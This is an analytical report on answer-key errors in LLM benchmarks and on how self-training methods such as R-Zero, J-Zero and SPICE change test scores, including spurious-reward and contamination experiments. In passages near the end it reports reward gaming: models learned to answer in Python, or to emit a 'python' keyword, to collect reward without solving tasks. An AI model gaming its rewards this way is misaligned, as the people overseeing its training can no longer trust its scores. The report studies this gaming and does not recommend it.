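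*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) analysed 165 questions from GPQA Diamond using item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Stronger models normally do better on a question. On 6 of these questions, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones settled on the same option that the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a very convincing wrong option, and GPQA's wrong options were written to mislead. The six questions are therefore candidates for review and do not confirm the 3.5%.

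Outside experts do not appear to have rechecked MMLU-Pro in a comparable way. Its makers corrected many errors before release, but we cannot tell from those corrections how many are left.

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports the result of Epoch's 2026 audit. Scores rose after the audit, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. An error can be in a problem's wording or in its answer, so the share of wrong answer keys may be well below 42%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions as separate tests, and a FrontierMath score is now hard to interpret without its version number.

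### Why the estimates differ

| Test and check | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, overlap with MMLU-Redux | 373 | Experts marked the question as flawed | 2.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, Recchia and colleagues | 198 | Validators judged the question unreliable | 3.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, organisers' audit | 200 | Experts disagreed with the key, with the author consulted | 15.4% |
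| Same exam, organisers' check of biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Several experts reviewed each question | About 18% |
| Same check, stricter count | The same subset | One expert dissented | 25% |
| Same exam, Zhai and colleagues | About 2,150 without images | Reviewers changed the wording or answer | About 26%, by the calculation above |
| Same exam, FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published papers contradicted the answer | 29% |
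| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | All four difficulty tiers | Epoch corrected an error | 42% |

Differences in how reviewers defined a fault and which subjects they checked can account for most of the spread in the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam. They cannot explain why every estimate for this exam is several times higher than those for MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Part of the reason must be that its questions are harder to write and check, but how the makers selected the questions probably matters as much.

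Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed. Take an invented pool in which 3% of the keys are wrong. Models match the right keys 85% of the time and the wrong keys 5% of the time. The filter then keeps

- 0.97 × 0.15 = 14.6% of the pool as questions with right keys;
- 0.03 × 0.95 = 2.9% of the pool as questions with wrong keys.

After filtering, wrong keys make up 2.9 / 17.4, or about 17%, of the remaining questions. Filtering raises this share without adding any errors, because it removes mostly questions with right keys. The share rises further as the filter models improve, reaching 37% if they match 95% of the right keys. A test maker who uses this method to stay ahead of better models therefore needs reviewers who are far more careful each time.

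GPQA Diamond used the opposite filter, keeping questions on which experts agreed with the answer key. Suppose 26% of the questions collected were faulty, and specialists matched the key on 80% of the sound questions and 25% of the faulty ones, as random guessing would. Their overall score would be 66%, close to the 65% that GPQA's makers measured. If a question needs two independent matches to survive, the surviving sound questions make up 0.74 × 0.8² = 47.4% of the original pool and the surviving faulty ones 0.26 × 0.25² = 1.6%. The faulty share therefore falls from 26% of the original pool to about 3% of the surviving questions, near what Recchia and colleagues found. This calculation underestimates the remaining faults if specialists share a misconception with the question's author, since both specialists would then confirm the same wrong answer.

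### What key errors do to a measured gain

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m its chance of matching a wrong key. Then

score = (1 − e)a + em

With e = 0.18 and m = 0.05, a model whose true accuracy is 50% scores 0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.05, or 41.9%. If training raises its true accuracy to 58%, it scores 48.5%, so a real gain of 8 points appears as a gain of 6.6 points.

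The change in score is (1 − e) times the change in a, plus e times the change in m. If m stays the same, errors in the key shrink a gain but cannot create one. The dispute over the exact error rate therefore matters less for before-and-after comparisons than for claims about absolute ability. An 8-point gain in a appears as 6.8 points at the organisers' error rate of 15.4% and as 5.7 points at FutureHouse's 29%. The smaller gain is harder to tell from chance.

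Uneven error rates are a bigger problem when researchers compare scores by subject to look for transfer. A true gain of 8 points shows as 7.6 in a subject where 5% of the keys are wrong and as 5.6 where 30% are. A reader could wrongly conclude that training helped more in the first subject. Zhai and colleagues found that their repairs raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, so error rates on Humanity's Last Exam probably vary by subject.

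Training can also raise m, which can raise the score without any gain in true accuracy. If a stays at 50% and m goes from 5% to 25%, the score rises by 0.18 × 20, or 3.6 points. Majority-vote training could do this when the wrong key reflects a common misconception, because training can then reward the wrong answer that the key marks as correct.

This risk is greatest on tests built from published exercises, because a model may have read the same faulty solutions that the test makers copied. It is lower on Humanity's Last Exam, because the screening would usually have removed a question if the filter models gave the same wrong answer as its key. The wrong keys that remain are therefore mostly answers that those models did not give.

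Wrong answer keys can raise a model's score by at most the percentage of questions that have them, even if the model goes from matching none of the wrong keys to matching all of them. On GPQA Diamond, with 7 doubtful questions, that limit is 3.5 points. If the 2.4% error rate from the MMLU sample holds for the whole test, wrong keys alone could not produce a 6-point gain on MMLU.

### Scores near the ceiling

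If a model answers every sound question correctly and never matches a wrong key, it scores 1 − e. For GPQA Diamond, counting the 7 unreliable questions as wrong keys gives 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. The best models now score about that high. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which collects scores from other evaluators, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4% in an October 2026 run by Epoch AI.

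These models may be missing exactly the faulty questions, or they may be giving the keyed answer where the key is wrong and missing some sound questions. Only a question-by-question comparison would show which. GPQA's maker points out on the NYU site that gains above the ceiling increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes. An expert can sometimes do this too. One GPQA physics question had an error in a formula, but a physicist could still work out which option its writer had intended.

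One question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a point, so the difference between 96.3% and 96.4% is meaningless. Epoch AI gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for a score near 85%, and the same calculation gives 1.4 points near 96%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page states that the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

A benchmark on which top models score near the ceiling can still distinguish a strong model from one that scores 70%, and a drop in score would reveal a large loss of knowledge after further training. Models with nearly the same score can also differ in how long they take to respond. In Vals AI's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% and averaged 20 seconds per response, while Grok 4.6 scored 94.7% and averaged three and a half minutes.

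The score is much less useful for comparing these models with people. Artificial Analysis compares the 96% with 65% for experts with PhDs, but the 65% comes from the unfiltered questions, including the faulty ones that GPQA Diamond was designed to exclude. At least one specialist matched the key on each Diamond question, so the gap between experts and models on those questions must be smaller than 31 points.

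Models have more room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai and colleagues' repairs raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 40.4% to 48.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 39.0% to 46.8%. Newer models probably score higher. The organisers expect models to reach a "noise ceiling" eventually and plan a regularly updated version for when they do. The ceiling would be near 85% if the organisers' own error estimate of 15.4% is right, and near 74% if every change by Zhai and colleagues fixed a real scoring fault, so a score of 80% could be below or above it.

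Most published self-training studies use small models that score far below any of these ceilings. Wrong keys make these models' real gains look smaller, but leave plenty of sound questions on which they can improve. The exception is a small model that starts at a few per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, because it may newly answer fewer questions than there are doubtful keys. A gain of 2 points on that exam is about 50 questions, while even the organisers' own estimate implies that experts dispute the answers to about 385.

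## Test scores before and after self-training

Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, scores about 51% on MMLU-Pro. After self-training, it scores between 53% and 59%, depending on the method and who ran the experiment. What such a gain means depends on what the model practised on and where its rewards came from.

### How four of the methods work

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, answers them. A round of training has three steps:

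1. The Challenger writes a problem and the Solver answers it ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch.
2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 problems. A program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and stores the most frequent answer as the label.
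3. The Solver trains on these problems with a majority-vote reward.

The Challenger gets a reward of 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.4 when eight match and nothing when all ten match, so it learns to write problems that divide the Solver's answers. But if five of the ten answers are the same wrong answer, the Challenger still gets the full reward and that answer becomes the label. VentureBeat reports that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as judged against a strong language model.

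*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a Python interpreter. A single model proposes and solves tasks about short programs. For example, the model might propose a program that doubles a number and adds one, with 4 as the input. The interpreter runs it and returns 9. The model can then practise in three ways: predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that produces 9, or writing the program from a few example inputs and outputs. The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of unsafe packages and gives the same output when run twice.

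The reward for proposing a task is 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, but it is zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A task that the model solves once in eight tries earns 0.875, while one it solves half the time earns 0.5, so the hardest solvable tasks earn the most reward. A correct solution earns 1, a wrong one in the required format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1, so the model practises answer format as well as reasoning.

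*SPICE* (2025) draws its tasks from a large collection of documents. The Challenger reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The solving model has to answer without seeing the passage. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the Challenger's reward for a valid question as

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

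where v is the variance of the sampled answers. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, v is p(1 − p). The reward is then 1 when half the answers are correct and 0.28 when nine in ten are. Unlike a majority vote, a label from a document can contain a fact that the model did not know.

All three methods need questions with short, checkable answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, published in August 2026, extend self-training to tasks such as writing a letter or planning a trip. They add a third model, the Judge, which gives any answer a score between 0 and 1. The Challenger earns more when the Solver's answers get low scores, and the Solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most. Finally, the Judge trains on pairs of answers, using

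loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the Judge separates the two answers more clearly.

Training the Judge on its own verdicts would reinforce its errors, so the method relies on two assumptions about which answer is better. The first is that the Solver's answer to a task should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. The second is that an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. The Solver's answer won 88% of the comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. The assembled answer won only 21% in the first round and stayed below 50% until the fourth, before reaching 70% to 80%. If Claude's verdicts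 are right, most pairs of the second type trained the Judge to prefer the worse answer during the early rounds.

### Scores for the same two base models

Most of these methods have results for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table also includes R-Few, Yu and colleagues' variant of R-Zero that uses a small set of human examples. The last column gives scores on one of two reasoning suites. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains puzzle-like tasks, such as working out who holds which object after several swaps, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is its more difficult successor.

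| Base model | Method | Reported by | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | J-Zero | Chu and colleagues | 51.70 → 58.60 | 26.53 → 29.35 | – | BBH 50.88 → 70.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero, rerun | Chu and colleagues | 51.70 → 55.55 | 26.53 → 28.63 | – | BBH 50.88 → 64.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | Huang and colleagues | 50.58 → 55.47 | 20.88 → 27.55 | – | BBEH 7.57 → 10.42 |
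| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero, rerun | Yu and colleagues | 51.6 → 54.2 | 25.4 → 27.8 | 26.3 → 36.4 | BBEH 8.1 → 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Absolute Zero | Yu and colleagues | 51.6 → 52.6 | 25.4 → 27.1 | 26.3 → 35.3 | BBEH 8.1 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | SPICE | Yu and colleagues | 51.6 → 58.1 | 25.4 → 30.2 | 26.3 → 39.4 | BBEH 8.1 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Few (5%) | Yu and colleagues | 51.6 → 56.2 | 25.4 → 29.4 | 26.3 → 39.9 | BBEH 8.1 → 11.8 |
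| Qwen3-8B | J-Zero | Chu and colleagues | 58.97 → 63.80 | 30.45 → 33.22 | – | BBH 66.21 → 78.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero, rerun | Chu and colleagues | 58.97 → 60.92 | 30.45 → 31.87 | – | BBH 66.21 → 71.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | Huang and colleagues | 58.97 → 61.53 | 28.33 → 31.38 | – | BBEH 8.63 → 10.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero, rerun | Yu and colleagues | 58.0 → 61.6 | 30.4 → 31.8 | 33.3 → 40.5 | BBEH 10.5 → 11.3 |
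| Qwen3-8B | Absolute Zero | Yu and colleagues | 58.0 → 62.5 | 30.4 → 33.5 | 33.3 → 36.8 | BBEH 10.5 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | SPICE | Yu and colleagues | 58.0 → 65.0 | 30.4 → 35.7 | 33.3 → 39.4 | BBEH 10.5 → 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Few (5%) | Yu and colleagues | 58.0 → 63.2 | 30.4 → 33.5 | 33.3 → 46.5 | BBEH 10.5 → 12.3 |

Yu and colleagues themselves ran R-Zero, R-Few and the base models, but copied the final scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper. In the rows for those two methods, the scores before and after self-training therefore come from different laboratories.

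The three versions of R-Zero report SuperGPQA gains of 6.7, 2.1 and 2.4 points for the 4B model. The final scores are within 1.1 points of each other, so nearly all of the difference between these gains comes from the scores before training. Chu and colleagues tightened R-Zero's marking code because it could randomly mark a wrong answer as correct. That change can only lower a score, so it doesn't explain why their base score is nearly 6 points higher than Huang and colleagues'. Different prompts or limits on answer length might explain the difference.

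*R-Zero* reports two different gains for the 4B model on general-domain tests. The abstract gives 7.54 points, but the averages in the results table rise from 26.34 to 31.15, a gain of 4.81 points.

Reruns of the same method can give opposite results. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a request together with a hint. The reward measures how much less likely a second model's original answer becomes once that model sees the hint, and the second model then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. The paper also reruns R-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base and reports that the model's score on the strictest measure of IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 43.1% to 37.6%. In Chu and colleagues' rerun, R-Zero raised that score from 46.4% to 50.5%. Inexperience with R-Zero probably doesn't explain the drop, since R-Zero and G-Zero have the same first author.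 However, the G-Zero experiments adjusted only a small set of numbers added to the model, which may have changed the outcome.

*G-Zero* contains no results on expert-written knowledge tests, but Chu and colleagues' rerun provides some. In their rerun, G-Zero raised the 4B model's MMLU-Pro score by 2.4 points but the 8B model's by only 0.5, and left the 8B model's BBH score unchanged.

Gains also vary between model families. On Chu and colleagues' tests with checkable answers, J-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 9.5 points and that of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.9. The Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so the difference may reflect this earlier training more than the model family.

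### Training on the test questions

TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, so its scores should be read separately from those in the table. *TTRL* (2025) reports that the trained model can score higher than the majority vote used to reward it, and that it scores close to a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

If a self-trained model scores close to a model trained on the test questions and their answers, then votes can replace an answer key in training. The model trained on the answers would be disqualified in ordinary testing. To find out how the self-trained model does on unseen questions, researchers could train it on half of the test and score it on the other half.

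The original procedure may be enough for someone with a fixed set of unsolved problems, but it gives them no way to check the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error in the vote into two parts. One part comes from sampling too few answers, and their method reduces its effects by making smaller updates when a vote is unreliable. The other part remains however many answers the model gives, because its most common answer is wrong. They conclude that detecting this second part generally requires outside supervision, which an expert-written test provides through its answer key.

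### Why some tests move more than others

In J-Zero's results, scores improve less on tests that require more specialist knowledge. The 4B model gains 20.0 points on BBH, 6.9 on MMLU-Pro and 2.8 on SuperGPQA. Differences in starting score do not explain this, because training also removed a smaller share of the model's errors on the more specialized tests (41% on BBH, 14% on MMLU-Pro and 4% on SuperGPQA). The order is the same for the 8B model.

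A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a BBH puzzle contains nearly everything needed to solve it, so a model can improve by working more carefully, while a question about the melting point of an obscure compound also requires a fact. If the model lacks that fact, neither a vote among its own answers nor a Judge's score will supply it. Self-training can still help when the model has the fact but fails to use it, as may often happen on MMLU-Pro, whose questions draw partly on school and introductory university material.

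The amount of calculation in each test is a less convincing explanation. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA place a similar emphasis on calculation, but J-Zero's gain on MMLU-Pro is more than twice its gain on SuperGPQA.

Other results don't fit the pattern well. In Yu and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero on the 4B model, scores rose by 10.1 points on GPQA Diamond, which requires graduate-level knowledge, but by only 2.3 on BBEH, which requires little specialist knowledge. BBEH is very hard, so difficulty seems to limit gains too. The GPQA Diamond gain is less impressive than it looks, because the base model scored 26.3% on a four-option test, barely above guessing, and may have failed to give usable answers to questions it could partly solve. The gain also amounts to only about 20 of the test's 198 questions.

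SPICE's results indirectly support the missing-facts explanation. SPICE draws its questions from documents, which can supply facts, so one would expect it to gain more than R-Zero if that explanation were right. On SuperGPQA, the 4B model gains 4.8 points with SPICE and the 8B model gains 5.3, compared with 2.4 and 1.4 for R-Zero in the same table. However, the SPICE scores come from another laboratory, and SPICE's training differs from R-Zero's in more than the source of the questions.

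Scores on knowledge-heavy questions therefore probably change less when the model gets no new information from outside. A firmer answer would need scores broken down by subject, or by recall and calculation, but the main results tables of these papers give only one number per test.

### The human input left in training

Names such as "zero data" and "data-free" refer to the training examples. People still supply other parts of the process, and how much they supply varies widely. Another example is Language Self-Play, which Kuba, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025). One model both writes requests and answers them, while a separate reward model scores the answers.

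| Method | Source of the tasks | Source of the reward | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Challenger | Majority vote | The choice of mathematics, instructions, difficulty limits |
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Python interpreter | The interpreter, three task types, one starter program |
| SPICE | Challenger with a document | Answer in the document | The document collection |
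| G-Zero | Proposer | Effect of a hint on the answer | A list of task types, rules for filtering answers |
| Language Self-Play | The model itself | Reward model and a self-grading score | The reward model, a seven-point grading instruction |
| J-Zero | Challenger | Judge | The Judge's starting version, sample requests |
| R-Few | Challenger with up to five human examples | Majority vote and human answers | Thousands of questions with answers |
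| TTRL | The test | Majority vote | The test questions |

All of these methods depend on the human text in pretraining. Apart from that, Absolute Zero is among the most self-contained. Its starter program only returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues state that the model could have begun without it.

J-Zero depends on people more than its name suggests, because human preferences were part of its reward before the first round. Its Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model that estimates which of two answers people would prefer. Skywork's developers built that model from human preference data, which they curated through "human-AI synergy", a phrase from their paper's title.

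To test how much the Judge's own training adds, Chu and colleagues trained the Challenger and Solver as usual but left the Judge, Skywork, unchanged. The 4B model's average on tests with checkable answers rose from 44.91 to 52.72, compared with 54.38 for the full method. So 82% of the full method's gain (7.8 of 9.5 points) did not require further training of the Judge. On open-ended tasks the share was 60%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from human preferences, because the frozen-Judge run also used self-written tasks. Measuring that would require repeating the training with a Judge that had never learned from human preference data.

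The choice of reward model can also bring in human judgement. Kuba and colleagues first used one from OpenAssistant, and in some experiments their model learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that did not help the user. Its rewards rose, but its scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, did not. Switching to a Skywork reward model solved the problem. The test of the final model had therefore influenced their choice of reward model. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model and the extent of human knowledge limit what their method can achieve. They report results only on AlpacaEval, so their work gives no evidence about expert-written tests.

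R-Few, from December 2025, deliberately adds human examples. Yu and colleagues took 1% or 5% (roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The Challenger gets zero to five of these examples before it writes each question. The Solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from humans and the Challenger, with extra weight on the human ones.

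With 5% of the collection, R-Few beats the rerun of R-Zero on MMLU-Pro by 2.0 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 8B model. The human examples may account for only part of this gain, because R-Few also changes how the program selects questions and gives the Challenger preliminary training in the required format. Increasing the examples fivefold had little effect on the 4B model's scores, which rose from 55.9 to 56.2 on MMLU-Pro and stayed at 29.4 on SuperGPQA. General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection, scores 62.8 and 32.5 on these benchmarks.

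R-Few has an advantage for an outside reader because the amount of human input is known, and researchers can vary it and see how the scores change. J-Zero's corresponding input is in the starting version of the Judge and is much harder to measure.

### How test scores select the checkpoint

Self-training often raises test scores at first and then lowers them. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4B model with R-Zero, its average on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after 15 steps, 48.4 after 30 and 49.1 after 45, then fell to 46.5 after 60. A smaller version, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after 15 steps. The reported result therefore depends on which checkpoint the researchers choose.

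*R-Zero*'s tables use the checkpoint from step 45, where the 4B model's mathematics average was highest. At step 60, the gain in mathematics would have been 3.9 points instead of 6.5. The project page also describes its general-domain results as peak performance during training.

Under J-Zero's explicit stopping rule, Chu and colleagues end training when the average score on either checkable or open-ended tests begins to fall, and keep the last checkpoint before the drop. Their appendix on evaluation lists the same tests that appear in the results, including MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BBH, and mentions no separate set for choosing the checkpoint. They therefore use the same answer keys to help select the final model and to measure it.

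Choosing a checkpoint by its test scores tends to make the selected score too high, because a checkpoint can look best partly by luck. It also brings expert judgement into training through the stopping rule, even though the reward uses no answer key. MMLU-Pro alone has limited influence, since it makes up one ninth of the average for checkable tests.

The rule may have helped J-Zero's rivals more than J-Zero here. R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round and then declined, so choosing their best checkpoint kept the later losses out of their scores. J-Zero's average rose in every round up to the tenth, which Chu and colleagues describe as the end of their training budget. If training did end there, J-Zero's last checkpoint was also its best, and it gained little from the rule. The simplest way to remove the doubt would be to fix the number of rounds in advance or to choose the checkpoint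 using questions that do not count towards the reported score.

### The case for general reasoning

Huang and colleagues argue that R-Zero does more than teach mathematics. Its Challenger writes only mathematics problems, yet scores also rise on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which include subjects such as law and biology. Solving mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model new legal facts. They conclude that training strengthened abilities the subjects share, such as keeping track of conditions and working through a problem in steps.

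Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument about transfer from code to mathematics. Training with Absolute Zero, which used only programming tasks the model wrote itself, raised the average score on six mathematics tests by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 15.2 points for its coding version. Six models that other teams had trained on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. If practice with code helped mathematics only by making the model more orderly, those six might have gained just as much.

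But the six models had different starting points. Four began from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already received instruction training and scored 37.0 in mathematics. The other two began from the same coding model as Absolute Zero, which scored 23.9, so they are the fair comparison. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero's gain of 15.2 is still much larger, though its penalty for badly formatted answers may account for some of the difference. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5 to 38.4 after self-play, close to the 37.0 that the Instruct version scored without it. Self-training may have brought out abilities that ordinary instruction training also brings out.

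Some or all of R-Zero's apparent transfer may be improvement in mathematics. In Yu and colleagues' rerun, the 4B model gained an average of 8.0 points on five mathematics tests. If it gained as much on the mathematics, science, engineering and computing questions that make up 43% of MMLU-Pro, and nothing elsewhere, its total score would rise by 3.4 points (0.43 × 8.0). The actual rise was 2.6 points, which is compatible with no improvement in law, history or psychology.

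The same calculation for J-Zero gives 3.0 points, well short of its actual gain of 6.9, so its improvement probably extends to other subjects. However, this is weak evidence of transfer from mathematics, because the model also practised explanation, analysis and advice during training. J-Zero's instructions limit mathematics and logic problems to about one in six of the Challenger's requests.

*R-Zero* includes a control in which the Solver trains on problems from an untrained Challenger. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this produced 3.6 of the 4.9 points gained on MMLU-Pro, so most of the improvement did not depend on the Challenger learning to find suitable problems. For OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, the score rose from 20.2 to 41.5 with the untrained Challenger and to 40.9 with the trained one. A change in how the model presents its answers is an obvious possible explanation for a score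 that doubles after brief practice on mathematics.

Qwen3-8B-Base's MMLU-Pro score, by contrast, fell from 59.0 to 54.1 with the untrained Challenger and rose to 61.5 with the full method. This favours R-Zero because it shows that practice on self-labelled mathematics does not automatically raise the score. Both runs used majority-vote rewards, so the comparison can show the value of training the Challenger but not the value of the reward.

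These comparisons also leave contamination open, since self-training could simply make a model recall answers from pretraining more reliably.

A before-and-after comparison alone can show that a complete procedure, including its human contributions, raised one model's score on one test under one way of marking. This is useful because it shows that a model learning from its own outputs need not get worse. The comparison does not show that the self-generated reward caused the gain, or that the model now reasons better in general.

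## Experiments with random and wrong rewards

Researchers can repeat the training with random rewards to find out how much of a gain the self-generated reward caused. The random rewards serve as a placebo. In a drug trial, patients who take a sugar pill often improve too, so doctors credit the drug only with the additional improvement.

The random-reward control uses the same questions and the same number of updates as the main run. If both runs improve by the same amount, the experiment hasn't shown that the self-generated reward had an effect, though it may have had one.

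Random rewards should do nothing on average. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each of eight answers and four of them get a reward of 1. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so every answer gets a weight of +1 or −1. A correct answer is as likely to get the positive weight as the negative one. This holds even if the model is usually right, because then most of the penalised answers are correct too.

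### Five rewards for the same model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can greatly raise a model's score. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, and changed only the reward between runs. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems on which the model scored 49.4% before training. They also used AIME 2024, a 30-question American school competition.

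| Reward | Answers that receive a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-answer | Those that match the known correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority-vote | Those that match the base model's most frequent answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | – |
| Wrong-answer | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 | 10.2 |
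| Format | Any answer written inside the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The placebo accounts for 21.4 of the 27.1 points gained with majority voting, which leaves 5.7 for majority voting itself. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2.8 points if the scores are treated as independent, so the remaining 5.7 points are only about two standard errors from zero.

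The random-reward run took longer to improve, reaching 65.0% after 150 steps and 70.8% after 300. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each setting. With a probability of zero, the score did not change, because giving every answer the same reward produces no update.

Shao and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result with the wrong-answer reward. A wrong label can be close to the right answer, so the reward favours reasoning that is mostly sound. The model also earns the reward only if it ends with an answer the program can read, so the reward partly trains format. A third possibility is that some "wrong" labels were right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, describes an experiment that used a model's own supposedly wrong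 answers as labels and found that 16.4% of them were correct.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly raised scores. On Llama and OLMo models, random and wrong-answer rewards brought little improvement and sometimes a loss. The two OLMo models gained significantly only from true answers. Test-time reinforcement learning, the majority-vote method that trains on the test questions, also brought strong gains on Qwen2.5 and few on the other families. If researchers have tried a self-training method only on Qwen models, its gain may therefore come from something in those models.

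### A habit of writing Python

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this switch from words to code would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0%, or about 59.5%. This 10-point gain is roughly half of what random rewards added. Shao and colleagues found a similar share in their own breakdown. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from questions on which the model had switched from words to code.

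They also induced the habit directly by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because that model's code reasoning was poor. In *Spurious Rewards*, even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, and the project page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt alone does.

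Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, and true-answer rewards also kept working. With true-answer rewards, the share of answers containing code first rose and then fell while the model's accuracy in plain language improved, which suggests that the model learned more than a habit of writing code.

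A wrong reward can raise or lower a score, depending on the behaviour it encourages. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing the word "python" raised its MATH-500 score. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which wrong answers containing "python" counted as correct. Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound reward, because the model learned to trigger the reward without solving the problem.

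Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. For errors that are random, they use the measure

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers refused)

A perfect reward has J = 1. Flipping 40% of the rewards at random lowers J to 0.2, but in one study Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. A coin toss rewards half the right answers and half the wrong ones, so J = 0 and, in theory, the model should learn nothing from the reward. The 21.4-point gain must therefore have come from something already in the model or the training procedure.

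### Completing questions from memory

The model may have memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this contamination by showing models only the beginning of each problem. One MATH-500 problem starts "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

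The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.60% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.17% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.00% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.37% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

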